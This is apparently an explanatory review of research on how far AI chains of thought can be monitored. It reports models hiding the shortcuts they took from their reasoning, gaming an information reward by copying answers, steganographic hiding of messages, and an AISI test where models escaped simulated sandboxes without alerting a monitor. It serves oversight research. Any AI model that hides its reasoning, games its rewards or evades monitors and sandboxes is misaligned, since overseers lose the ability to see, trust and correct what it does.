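Anwar, Bakker and colleagues report substantial gains in all three settings, but in mathematics the information reward improved on the monitor's reward by only 0.07. In Python and mathematics, the monitor's reward raised coverage but made the monitor less accurate. The rater may have given credit for thorough explanations that weren't the real ones. Legibility, rated on the same scale, was at least 3.9 throughout, so the reasoning was easy to follow even when it concealed the cheating.

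An overseer could use a fall in I(O; Z | X) during training as a warning that the monitor is becoming less accurate. With the task and monitor rewards, the two fell together in Python and mathematics, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. In Lean the correlation was −0.10, so the warning would have failed there.

When training rewarded the information directly, the correlations fell to 0.35 in Python and 0.04 in mathematics. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward broke the link between monitoring and concealment. The correlations may also have fallen because both of the quantities being compared stayed high and so varied little. Either way, an overseer learns less from a high value after training has aimed for it, as with the signalling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues.

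A model might also earn the information reward just by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when the prompt explained the formula and how to exploit it.

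A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases under either revealing prompt, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward. That conclusion seems a little too confident, because the judge looked for intentional attempts to exploit the grader, and a model can make such an attempt without writing down its intention. The estimated information was also 26% higher with the first revealing prompt than with the ordinary one, a difference they consider unimportant. Because the score compares chains of thought, copying an answer should earn little if the other chains lead to the same answer.

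### Information that only some readers can use

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a measure that depends on the reader. Steganography is the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking text.

They build on an existing idea called usable information. Let V be a family of decoders, such as all the ways in which a certain model could use a text. Let U be the highest average score that any decoder in V can achieve on some task Y, given the input X. The usable information in a text Z is then the improvement that Z makes possible:

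I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

Usable information is a listener benefit, calculated for the best decoder the listener could use. A text in French has no usable information for readers who know only English, however much mutual information it carries. Translating it would give them usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information.

The test for hidden content compares two readers. One is the intended reader, who may know a private code. The other is a sentinel, a trusted agent with similar abilities that doesn't know the code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues define the steganographic gap as

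Δ = I_rec − I_sen

where I_rec is the text's usable information for the intended reader and I_sen is its usable information for the sentinel. Dividing by I_rec gives the share of the benefit that the sentinel can't obtain.

Suppose the intended reader and the sentinel each solve 40% of a set of problems without the model's written reasoning. With it, the intended reader solves 75% and the sentinel 47%. The reasoning raises the intended reader's score by 35 percentage points and the sentinel's by 7. The gap is 28 points, or four-fifths of the intended reader's gain.

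The older approach to detecting hidden messages compares a suspicious text with texts known to be innocent, but nobody has such a sample for a model's reasoning. Strange wording is also an unreliable sign, because hidden content can read normally and odd phrases can be harmless by-products of training. The gap avoids both difficulties by measuring what readers do with a text. In controlled experiments, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor.

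The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. If the intended reader is simply better at mathematics than the sentinel, it will get more out of an open proof, and the gap will be positive even though nothing is hidden. The result also depends on the task, since a test on mathematics problems would probably not reveal a message about how to avoid an audit. And the share is unstable when the text hardly helps either reader. If the intended reader gains one point and the sentinel none, the share is 100%.

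A gap between readers isn't by itself evidence of dishonesty. Moritz's message about meeting at 16.15 would have been more useful to Kin than to an eavesdropper, but it was honest towards Kin. Agents that have worked together for a long time may develop a similar shorthand. An overseer can tell from the gap that a monitor is missing something, but has to investigate further to find out why.

### A training run in which shortcuts went unmentioned

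A model can hide information from a monitor without a private code by leaving it out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

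The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. An overseer who counted only those words would have thought the penalty was working.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although comparing two runs can't rule out chance.

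To express the change as mutual information, one has to assume how common shortcuts were. Suppose the model took one in 20% of tasks and never mentioned a shortcut that it hadn't taken. Whether a task involves a shortcut then has an entropy, h(0.2), of 0.722 bits. At the start, the model stays silent in 82.2% of tasks, and 2.7% of those silent tasks involve a shortcut. The information in the mentions is therefore

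0.722 − 0.822 × h(0.027) = 0.57 bits

At the end, the model is silent in 87.3% of tasks, and 8.3% of those tasks involve a shortcut. The information falls to 0.36 bits. The last column of the next table also accounts for a 26% increase in the frequency of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End, same number of shortcuts | End, 26% more shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a shortcut | 20% | 20% | 25.2% |
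| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Information in the mentions | 0.57 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Chance of a shortcut when the model is silent | 2.7% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Unmentioned shortcuts per 1,000 tasks | 22 | 73 | 92 |

The last column is worse for an overseer than the middle one because more shortcuts go unnoticed, but its mutual information is higher. This is because shortcuts are more common there, which leaves more uncertainty for the mentions to remove. From the first column to the last, mutual information falls by less than a third while the number of unnoticed shortcuts quadruples.

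Whether the signal became less reliable depends on how the monitor interprets reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut. Under the assumptions here, every mention of a shortcut is true at both the start and the end, so checking only the model's statements would show no decline. If the monitor takes the absence of a mention to mean "no shortcut", the reasoning is accurate about shortcuts in 97.8% of tasks at the start but 92.7% at the end, even without a rise in shortcuts. A decoder frozen at the start would then score 0.31 bits, slightly below the 0.36 bits available to a refitted one.

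It is less clear that the model became dishonest, because a model could learn to avoid penalized words without aiming to mislead a monitor. A monitor that relied on those words would still be misled.

### Models that can leave more unwritten

Developers can avoid the specific mistake in Google's example. A more general trend may be harder to stop, as models learn to do more without writing their reasoning down. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues point out that if a model can't solve a task without its chain of thought, the reasoning must carry some information about the output. They also cite earlier work that found models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks. The trend leaves fewer tasks on which monitors have this assurance.

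*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures.

In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and cover only mathematics, but they suggest that a model could now plan something fairly complicated with no trace in its chain of thought.

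In another test, models were told to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed. AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, models were told to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

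The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The sandbox result suggests that overseers can't easily rely on actions alone if a model's reasoning becomes less informative. The monitor had no access to the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reading it has stopped working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to use one frontier model to review both the actions and the reasoning of another.

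### Looking for coalitions in hidden states

If agents write down less of what matters, an overseer with access to their networks could look inside those networks for connections between agents. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) propose a way to find groups of agents that are working together, secretly or openly. They record each agent's hidden state, the list of numbers its network computes internally, over many samples, and estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of each pair of agents. They then build a graph of the agents in which stronger links mean more shared information, and an algorithm splits the graph where the links are weakest.

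Suppose four agents form two pairs, with 0.8 bits shared within each pair and 0.1 bits between any two agents from different pairs. Splitting the graph between the pairs cuts four weak links, totaling 0.4 bits. Separating one agent from the rest would cut one strong link and two weak ones, totaling 1.0 bits, so the algorithm finds the pairs. The average information across all links would show that the agents were connected but not which of them belonged together.

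Berg and colleagues report that the method recovered the groups they had built into teams of small neural networks and correctly rejected cases where agents behaved alike without sharing information. In their test with a language model, they treated positions in a prompt as separate agents, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on several language models talking to each other.

They stress that mutual information is observational. Two agents' hidden states may be related because the agents influence each other or because both received the same input. In their main test with small networks, agents in the same group saw the same target, so their hidden states would probably have been related even before training, without any cooperation. To tell a coalition from a shared input, an overseer would have to intervene, for instance by changing what one agent receives and checking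 whether the other agents' hidden states change too.
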